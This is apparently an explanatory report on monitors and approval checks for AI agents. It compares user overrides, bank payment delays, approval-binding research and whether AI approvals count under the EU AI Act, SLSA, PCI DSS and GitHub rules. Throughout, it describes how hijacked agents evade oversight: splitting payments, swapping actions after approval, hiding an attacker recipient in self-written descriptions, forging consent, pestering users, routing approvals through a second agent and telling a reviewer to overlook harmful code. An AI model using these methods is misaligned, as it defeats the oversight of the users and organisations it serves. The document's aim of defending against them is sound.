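Suppose the agent wants to delete a folder of old drafts to free some space. The case for letting the user overrule the monitor is strongest here, because the files are hers and she knows whether she needs them. The main risk is that the agent has picked the wrong folder, so her approval should name the folder. Anthropic applies this idea to forced deletions. If the command contains a placeholder instead of a folder name, and nothing in the conversation shows what it stands for, the classifier blocks the command until the user names the exact path or the agent writes it out. If the folder holds a client's only copy of something, the decision to delete it is no longer entirely the user's.

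Paying a new payee also puts her own money at risk, but someone else profits if she is wrong, and that person may be the one urging her to override. Saying "yes, pay it" adds little, because she has already approved the invoice once. If she phones the printer and then updates the saved payee, the monitor has a new fact to check, and the block clears without an override. She should make the final decision on this payment, but only after looking for evidence that a thief doesn't control.

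When an agent handles other people's data, their consent matters, not the user's. Suppose a user's agent tries to paste the email addresses of her client's customers into a public report about a software fault. Anthropic's rules for Claude Code let the agent include such details, if it fetched them from a live service, only when the user has named both the details and the recipient. This prevents accidental leaks, but the user's approval doesn't mean the customers have agreed. A monitor can't find out whether they would, so it will sometimes block a publication to which everyone has consented. A denial she can't overrule is still reasonable here, because a mistaken one is only a small inconvenience. She can publish the details by hand, which also makes it clear who chose to publish them.

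In the fourth case, the designer has access to a client's website, and her agent proposes to change its address settings, which could take the site offline. By default the classifier blocks changes like this, along with releases to live services and commands on a shared computer cluster that reach beyond what the user named. A specific request from the user can lift these blocks, but the classifier can't verify that the client gave her the authority to make the change. The client knows whether she has that authority, so the designer can ask the client to be the second approver. The client can also set limits on the site itself, such as configuring its code repository to reject direct changes to the main branch from both the agent and the designer.

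These cases suggest that the user's right to overrule the monitor should depend on who would bear the loss and whether she has evidence of her own. A single rule for everything the monitor blocks would be too strict for the old drafts or too lax for the customers' addresses.

### How UK banks delay suspicious payments

A monitor could also delay an action instead of refusing it. Similarly, new rules have let UK banks hold an outgoing transfer for up to four business days since 30 October 2024. The government wanted to give banks time to reach victims and "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent", in the words of a Treasury minister quoted in EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*.

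The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) gives the conditions for delaying a payment. The bank needs reasonable grounds, with an objective basis in fact, to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. An unusual payment isn't suspicious for that reason alone, though it may justify a first inquiry. The bank should use the delay to contact the payer or others, such as the police, and should hold the money no longer than it needs to. By the end of the next business day, it must normally tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and what she can do to help the bank decide.

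The bank must also cover interest and charges that the customer incurs directly because of a delay, such as a fee for paying a bill late, but not wider losses such as a missed investment. The rules don't extend the bank's right to refuse a payment. Some respondents to the FCA's consultation warned that a customer who trusts the fraudster may react to a refusal by paying through another bank. The FCA therefore made clear that a bank may use the delay to try to talk the customer out of the payment.

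A monitor could handle the printer's invoice in much the same way. It could hold the transfer until the next working day, tell the designer that the account number differs from the one she saved, and suggest that she check the change by calling the printer on the phone number she already had. The delay would give her a night to reconsider, away from the email that persuaded her, and if the change is real, the printer would get its £2,400 a day late.

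The comparison with banks has limits. A bank holds the money, so its delay binds both the customer and any software acting for her. A monitor can delay only the agent, so the designer could still make the transfer herself within a minute. Bank staff can also call a customer and argue with her, while a monitor can only display a message. An AI provider that loses nothing from the delays it causes also has less reason than a bank to keep them short. Finally, a delay is the wrong tool when waiting does harm, for example if the agent is trying to shut down a malicious program.

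The default when time runs out matters as much as the length of the delay. If a held action went ahead automatically, an attacker would only have to wait until the designer was asleep, so denying it is safer. Claude Code does this for one kind of command, the deletion of critical folders such as the user's home folder. In a terminal, it shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown and denies the command if nobody answers, even in the mode that turns off most checks. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is present can take as long as she likes. After three unanswered prompts, Claude Code denies further deletions of this kind immediately until the user sends a new message.

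### Limits the user sets in advance

Before the agent starts work, a user can also decide what it may not do. At that point she won't be tempted to say yes just to get a half-finished task done. In Claude Code, she can do this with the prompt rules, denial rules and hard denials described earlier. Ordinary software enforces a denial rule in every mode, including the one without checks.

A user with no administrator can remove her own limits as easily as she set them. A provider could apply new restrictions at once but wait a day before loosening old ones. She would still control her rules, but a thief on the phone with her couldn't get a limit removed during the call.

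The most dangerous settings should also be out of the agent's reach. Anthropic lets users of the mode without checks turn off the prompt for deleting critical folders, but Claude Code reads that setting only from the environment in which the user launches it, not from its settings files. Nobody can switch a running session to that mode unless the user enabled it at the start.

Limits are less useful when the agent helps write them. Anthropic offers a command that has Claude Code draft the list of trusted destinations from the project's files and the agent's recent commands. The user accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit individual entries afterwards. This saves work, but a hostile file in the project might get an attacker's address onto the list, so the user needs to read the draft before accepting it.

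A hijacked agent can also evade a limit on amounts by splitting a payment. If the designer requires her approval only for payments above £500, the agent could send the thief £2,400 in five payments of £480. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) tested this kind of splitting with a simulated agent in *Approve What, Exactly?*. It succeeded every time when nothing limited the total, but never when the system asked for a new approval after five actions, or $200 in payments, within ten minutes.

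Standing permission to "allow similar" actions can block more bad actions or let more through, depending on how carefully the user reads requests. In the same tests, an agent tried to use an earlier approval for a new recipient. One simulated user read the main details but sometimes missed a changed recipient. She let through 20% of these attempts without standing permissions and none with them, because the software compared the recipients for her. Another simulated user often approved without reading. Standing permissions raised her rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless click also approved later actions. A one-time override, like the one in Codex, limits that damage.

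Even a one-time override should lapse if circumstances change. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which users approved bank transfers on condition that a minimum balance remained. Another payment then took the balance below that minimum, but one widely used software framework still made the transfer in all four approved cases. In four more cases, the user withdrew approval for one transfer and asked for another, but the software executed the old transfer before it processed the new message.

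### Proving that the user approved

An override is worthless if the agent can produce it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from an earlier security study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if both someone who has taken control of the agent cannot produce the approval and the approval is valid only for the exact action that will run. The second condition resembles a European rule for online payments, which makes the code a customer enters valid only for the amount and payee she was shown.

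The two conditions stop different attacks. If the designer gives a genuine approval on her phone but it says only that the agent may continue, a hijacked agent could change the account number after she clicks. In the tests, this substitution always succeeded when the approval didn't name the action, and never when the software fixed every detail of the action and ran only the stored version. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this protection in eight approval mechanisms from the agent-building frameworks they examined. In four of them, another party could change the action after approval.

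The agent can also mislead her before she clicks, if it writes the description she reads. In one example, a user asked an agent to email a report to a manager. The agent added an attacker as a hidden recipient and didn't mention this in its description. Kodathala and colleagues showed the request to 15 AI models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's description, and all 15 refused when they saw a summary that ordinary software generated from the email command.

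Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the generated summaries. They refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the summaries, and none when they saw the descriptions. Most of those refusals came from a flaw in the test, which put dummy text in the summaries where a real message would have been. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

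If an agent asks to pay the user's printer, the override screen should show the amount, the full account number and a note that the number differs from the saved one. All of this should be generated from the transfer that will run, not worded by the agent. It may be better to leave out the agent's explanation entirely. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated a user who believed whatever the agent wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time even with a trustworthy summary on the same screen, and 5% of the time without the explanation. No people took part in any of these tests, so they can't show how often a real user would read the summary.

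The channel through which an override arrives matters as much as its wording. Codex meets the first condition better than Claude Code, because text in a file can't imitate Codex's marker for overrides. In Claude Code, an approval can be a sentence in the conversation, which the classifier reads from the session's record. An agent that could write to that record might forge its user's consent. Anthropic's default rules forbid this, but the classifier has to recognise the attempt. A barrier that didn't depend on a model's judgement would be stronger. Kodathala and colleagues tested neither product.

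Moving the approval to a phone made no measurable difference in the experiments, but the simulated attacker never took over the computer's display. A phone would help against an attacker who did, or if someone else were using the designer's laptop. It wouldn't stop an agent from sending request after request until she gave in. Even with limits on how often the agent could ask, this succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials against a simulated user. None of these measures helps if the screen shows the request accurately and she approves it because she believes the thief.

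### Keeping a record of overrides

A log of overrides can help the designer find out which ones were mistakes, though it can't stop a bad one. If she overrides the same block every week and nothing goes wrong, she should probably change the rule. If an override led to a loss, she can use the log to show her bank or her client exactly what she approved. For that, the agent must be unable to alter the log. Kodathala and colleagues found no agent framework that produced a signed approval record an outsider could verify.

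The log should also record what happened after each decision. Deng and colleagues tested 59 published workflows for n8n, a tool that automates office tasks, by approving and rejecting the same action in each. In four, the action went ahead after the user clicked "Reject". One sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production and one published a social media post. None of these three checked which button the user had clicked. The fourth marked the rejected item as approved.

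The opposite failure occurred in tests of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, where half of the approved actions never ran after the software paused and resumed, although the approvals were still on file. Deng and colleagues chose the workflows and tests to find such faults, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. But a designer who saw only "rejected" in her log would have no reason to check whether the payment had gone out, so the log should show the bank's record of the transfer next to her decision.

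## Does an AI's approval count as a second person's approval?

The designer may have to show a client, an auditor or an insurer that a second party approved what her agent did. Whether a monitor's approval will satisfy them depends on the wording of the rule they apply. The EU's AI Act and the strictest level of a software security standard require human approvers. Payment-card rules accept automated code review, but the body that writes them advises against letting AI give a manager's approval. In September 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub began letting an AI's approval count if an administrator enables it.

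### Two natural persons in the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match until at least two natural persons, each with suitable training and the authority to decide, have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

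"Natural person" is the legal term for a human being, as opposed to a company. So neither a monitor nor the provider that runs it can be one of the two, although a provider could supply trained people. "Separately" also seems to exclude the primed checks that were common among nurses, where one nurse told the other what to expect.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A waiver removes the requirement for a second person without replacing that person with a machine.

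A shopkeeper who worked alone and used such a system would have to find another trained person before acting on a match. The paragraph doesn't apply to the designer's payments, because her agent doesn't identify anyone from their face or voice.

### Two trusted persons in SLSA

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a voluntary standard for judging how well a program's producers protect it from tampering. SLSA's *Source* sets four levels for controlling changes to code. The first three cover keeping old versions, recording who changed what, and enforcing the project's own technical controls, but they don't require a second reviewer.

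At Level 4, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, such as the main version of the code. A trusted person is a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. The person who uploads a change can be one of the two. If an agent uploads it under its own account, two humans have to review it. In either case, a monitor's approval doesn't count as one of the two.

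SLSA makes an exception for a "trusted robot", which is automation that the organisation has authorised for defined purposes. The organisation may permanently exempt such a robot from a policy, for example to let it merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. One of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, a program that updates the outside software a project relies on.

Someone who maintains a software project alone might want to exempt her coding agent in this way. But a robot counts as trusted only if no one can unilaterally influence its identity or code, and she can change what her agent does with one sentence. She could reply that a sentence isn't code, but that reading would defeat the purpose of a level meant to prevent unilateral changes. Even a valid exemption only lets the robot skip review, without making it a reviewer of her work.

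She can therefore reach Level 3 alone but not Level 4. An older version of SLSA gave a repository with a single trusted person as an example. To reach Level 4, she would need someone she trusts to change the code as well as approve it, so a volunteer who can only comment wouldn't count. Many sole maintainers could reasonably stop at Level 3 and use an AI reviewer to catch some mistakes.

### Automated review under the payment-card rules

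The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires businesses that handle card data to review the code of any custom software in their card systems for vulnerabilities before release. The review can be manual, automated or both.

For a manual review, the standard requires a knowledgeable reviewer other than the author, and management must then approve the release. Someone with formal accountability for releases counts as management if they are neither the author nor the reviewer, so a manual review appears to need three people. A programmer who writes the payment page for her own online shop can't meet those conditions alone, but they don't apply if she uses an automated review.

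An AI code reviewer could plausibly do that job if it looks for security flaws and she fixes the ones it finds. Auto mode and Auto-review judge whether an agent may take an action, not whether finished code is secure.

The same standard requires businesses to separate roles between test systems and live ones, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. One purpose of this separation is to prevent fraud, since two people would have to collude to hide something. A business with too few staff can use other procedures that provide accountability. In the standard's example, one person uses a powerful account on the test system and a separate, more limited account on the live one.

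That is the closest any of these rules comes to accommodating someone who works alone. Separate accounts reduce the damage from a slip or a stolen password, but they don't involve anyone who might refuse a request. A monitor could at least refuse one, but the programmer would still have to persuade an assessor that it provided accountability.

The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* states that AI systems "cannot accept or take on responsibility" and are therefore unsuitable for giving management-level approval. They may supply information for an approval decision and carry out the decision afterwards. The responsible human might approve a whole class of software updates in advance, or each update separately, depending on the risk. A lone user's standing rules could serve as approval in advance, but that user would still be the only person who had approved the actions a monitor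 allowed under those rules.

The guidance is more permissive about protective actions, allowing an AI to isolate part of a network during an attack without waiting for a human. However, the Council warns that attackers could exploit this to cause shutdowns. By analogy, it is easier to justify letting a monitor block an action on its own than letting it approve one.

### Copilot's approvals on GitHub

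On GitHub, a project can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges a pull request. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, also reviews pull requests, but according to GitHub's documentation in July 2026, it could only leave comments, so its reviews didn't count towards the required number.

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that Copilot's approval can count the same as a teammate's. The feature is in public preview and is off unless an administrator allows it. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new change to the code cancels the approval.

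GitHub offers the feature on both individual and business plans, so a sole maintainer can use it. She could require one approval on her project, let Copilot give it, and merge her own work. The pull request would satisfy GitHub's rule but not SLSA Level 4, because Copilot isn't a human. As the project's administrator, she could also remove the approval requirement. Anyone who relies on her software should therefore check who approved the changes rather than count the approvals.

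According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot's reviewer also reads a project's custom instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. This lets programmers test new instructions before adopting them, but an agent could also propose harmful code and, in the same pull request, tell the reviewer to overlook it. The reviewer might ignore that instruction, but in a finance department, a clerk who submits a payment doesn't get to change how her colleague checks it.

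GitHub is stricter when Copilot writes the code. A user who asks Copilot to create a pull request can approve it, but her approval doesn't count towards the required number, and GitHub says that someone else must approve it. This rule treats the user and her agent as one party, and the designer and her agent are in the same position with the printer's invoice. The word "someone" leaves open whether Copilot's reviewer could supply the missing approval, in which case one company's AI would both write and approve the change.

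### The treasurer and the designer

None of these four rules governs an ordinary bank transfer, so none requires the designer to have a second approver for the £2,400 payment to the printer. If she uses a monitor, she does so for her own protection. A client's contract might still require two people to approve changes to the client's website, and she should ask the client before counting a monitor as one of them.

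Suppose a small charity's rules require two trustees to approve any payment over £1,000. The treasurer may do all the bookkeeping alone with an AI agent, but an AI monitor's approval doesn't count because the monitor isn't a trustee. If the rules said only "dual approval", she could argue that it did count. The other trustees should decide whether it does before she relies on the monitor's approval, because they are the people the rule protects.

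Unlike the designer, she also has a second person with a duty to help. Her agent can prepare the payment, a monitor can compare the account number with the charity's records, and another trustee can approve the payment through his own bank login. If he gives her his password to save time, her agent could supply both approvals. The bank's software would accept them, even though only one person had seen the payment.

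### What an approver adds besides catching mistakes

A sufficiently accurate monitor would be enough for catching mistakes, but a second human approver also provides other safeguards. An employer can question, discipline or, in some cases, sue the colleague in the finance department, and a dishonest clerk would have to recruit her to commit fraud. A provider could supply some of these safeguards by contract.

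Shi and DiFranzo, following earlier work on public accountability, treat accountability as a process in which someone must be able to question the actor (here, the approver), judge the answer and require a correction or some other consequence. A log can be evidence in that process but can't replace it. GitHub says Copilot doesn't see replies to its review comments and won't answer them, so it is hard to question. Asking a model later why it approved a payment only partly solves this, because it may produce a new explanation unrelated to the original verdict. A provider could promise to keep the evidence, the model version and the reason recorded at the time, and to have an employee answer questions about them.

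Compensation is the easiest part to put in a contract. Under current terms, the user bears most losses, but a provider that agreed to cover them could pay a larger claim than most colleagues could.

The threat of discipline is harder to supply. The PCI Security Standards Council recommends that a single human be ultimately responsible for an AI's actions, even when a large team runs the system. A provider could name such a person, but she would be responsible for a huge number of approvals she had never seen. The risk to her job might make her test the monitor more carefully, but it wouldn't make anyone give the printer's invoice a closer look.

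An AI monitor doesn't force a would-be thief to find an accomplice, as a second human approver does. When a second trustee must approve payments, a treasurer who wants to steal from her charity has to approach that trustee, who may refuse and tell everyone else. That risk may stop her from trying. A monitor can't be bribed, which is an advantage over a trustee, but the treasurer doesn't need its help. She can make the payment herself or change the monitor's rules, and if it blocks her agent, she has lost nothing by trying. A provider could agree to lock the rules and notify the charity's chair of every block. This would restore much of the deterrent, but only because a second person, the chair, would learn of the attempt.

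### What providers should disclose

Before relying on a contract like this, a user would need to know how the monitor works, but public sources usually omit the details needed to judge whether a check is independent. Shi and DiFranzo surveyed 63 public sources and found clearly independent validation in only 4. Another 36 described some form of checking, but not in enough detail to establish its independence. Of the rest, 20 were unclear, 2 had no independent check, and the question didn't apply to 1.

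A checker counted as independent only if it was separate from the part of the system that acted or used meaningfully different evidence. Calling the same model again didn't automatically qualify. One researcher did the main classification and no second researcher repeated it independently, so another reader might have drawn the line between "clear" and "partial" differently.

Shi and DiFranzo recommend that documentation state four things:

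- who or what checks the action
- what evidence the checker receives
- how that evidence differs from what the agent relied on
- what happens when the check fails

Anthropic's documentation of auto mode covers most of this. It makes clear that the classifier has little independent evidence, since it sees only part of what the agent saw, plus a few facts that Claude Code checks for itself. OpenAI identifies its current reviewing model only by a label. Disclosure lets a user see that a check isn't independent, but doesn't make the check independent.

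### Separating duties between programs

Jing tested whether separation of duties can work inside the software that runs an agent. In the design, a planner drafts an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or requires approval. An executor runs only actions that have passed the gate, and an auditor later reviews the log. The gate is a rule engine with 17 rules, not an AI monitor.

An approval covers one use of the exact file the gate examined. In the first version, an agent could get a harmless script approved, replace it with a different one and have the replacement run. Making the executor check the file again raised the share of tampering and approval-reuse attacks that were blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

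The full benchmark had 313 cases. The table shows results for 54 harmless tasks and 117 attacks that disguised a forbidden command, for example by writing a folder's name in an unusual form.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

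The four roles alone let almost a third of the attacks through, so much of the final protection came from the sandbox. The sandbox also caused all of the false blocks, because it allowed changes in fewer folders than the gate did. The test included only 54 harmless tasks, so the true rate of false blocks could be from about 5% to 22%.

Jing used a simplified model of the sandbox for these figures and then ran some of the attacks against the real one. The success rate was similar, at 5 of 66, but individual results often differed. In one case, the agent deleted a file outside its permitted folder because the sandbox didn't guard against deletions on a different drive.

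The log also lost records when several programs wrote to it at once, about 10% with two programs and 31% with eight. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns. An incomplete log would be a serious problem for a lone user who had to prove what she or her monitor had approved.

Jing also tested a simpler approach, which was to tell a model to require approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. These figures include attacks for which the model requested approval, on the assumption that the agent would grant its own request. They therefore don't reliably measure how often a model recognises danger, but they show that a request for approval gives little protection if the agent can also answer it.

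Adding a second agent doesn't necessarily fix this. Jing quotes an industry analysis warning that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other". Suppose the designer sets up a "finance agent" to approve what her invoice agent proposes. If the invoice agent can write the finance agent's instructions, it can instruct the finance agent to approve the thief's account. The log will then show approvals from two names, though both resulted from the same invoice. The risk isn't confined to home-made systems. Jing notes that Microsoft's guidance for businesses cites a similar arrangement in financial services, where one agent prepares transactions and another validates them.

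Jing left collusion between agents out of the tests, so they don't show how often it would succeed. The design keeps the gate, its rules and the log where the agent can't change them, which suggests that an approving agent would need the same protection, with its own login and instructions that the requesting agent can't edit. This can separate the designer's agent from its approver, but the designer still controls both accounts, as does anyone who takes over her laptop.
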